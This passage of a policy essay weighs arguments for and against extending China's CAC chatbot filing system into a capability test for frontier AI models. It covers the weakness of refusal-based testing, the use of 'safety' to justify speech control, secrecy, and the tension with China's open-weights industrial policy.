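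### Arguments for and against building on the Chinese system

One argument for reusing the Chinese system is that the CAC already has powers that took years to build. It can require access before launch and keep a service off the market, while the British and American institutes mostly rely on developers' consent. The CAC has also adapted the system before. Singer and Sheehan describe how it created its registry for recommendation algorithms, used it to learn what information was useful and which interventions were feasible, and then adapted it for chatbots. Officials could adapt it again by adding a capability test to the filing for the strongest models. Xi Jinping's warning that AI could bring unprecedented risks suggests some interest at the top of the Chinese state.

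The main practical objection is that the CAC's experience is in a different kind of testing. Singer and Sheehan report that its audit teams concentrated on answers to politically sensitive questions, and someone who can recognise a separatist slogan may not know whether an exploit works. Few people do, and developers compete to hire them. Adding some weapons questions to the existing question bank would be an easy way to hide this weakness. Every model that refused to answer them would seem to have passed a test for extreme risks, although nobody had measured its abilities. That could be worse than having no test, because officials and users might stop worrying.

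The political objection is that a government can use safety as a reason to control speech. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the CAC's standards already do this by imposing rules in the name of AI safety that follow the Party's system of information control. The Chinese word *ānquán* makes this easy because it means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for topics as different as bioweapons and statements about Taiwan.

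This objection has less force in China than elsewhere. The CAC can already block a chatbot for its political answers, so a capability test would add little to its control over speech. The risk is greater in a country without a content test. If its law let a regulator suspend any model that threatened "security" or enabled "manipulation", a later government could stretch those words to cover unwelcome opinions. A narrower law could list specific abilities, such as taking over a computer network, and give the testing to an agency with no authority over speech. Even then, the two kinds of testing could be combined again, because governments find it convenient to have one agency do both. CAISI, for example, measured hacking skill and political censorship in the same evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

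Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since nobody should publish the best test questions about nerve agents. But CAISI keeps its biology questions private while still publishing its methods, many of its scores and their margins of error. The CAC, by contrast, publishes a list of services that passed. If it blocked a model, citing extreme risk, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was the model's hacking ability or its frankness about Xi.

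The hardest conflict may be with China's industrial policy. A capability test for open models has to come before publication, and a serious result would mean delaying the weights or keeping them private. Luong reports that China has committed fully to open models because wide adoption brings improvements, which bring more adoption. Withholding a leading model's weights would slow a strategy that the government wants to succeed, whereas blocking a political answer only slightly inconveniences a company. The published accounts of the filing procedure don't describe the CAC ever withholding weights because of a model's capabilities.
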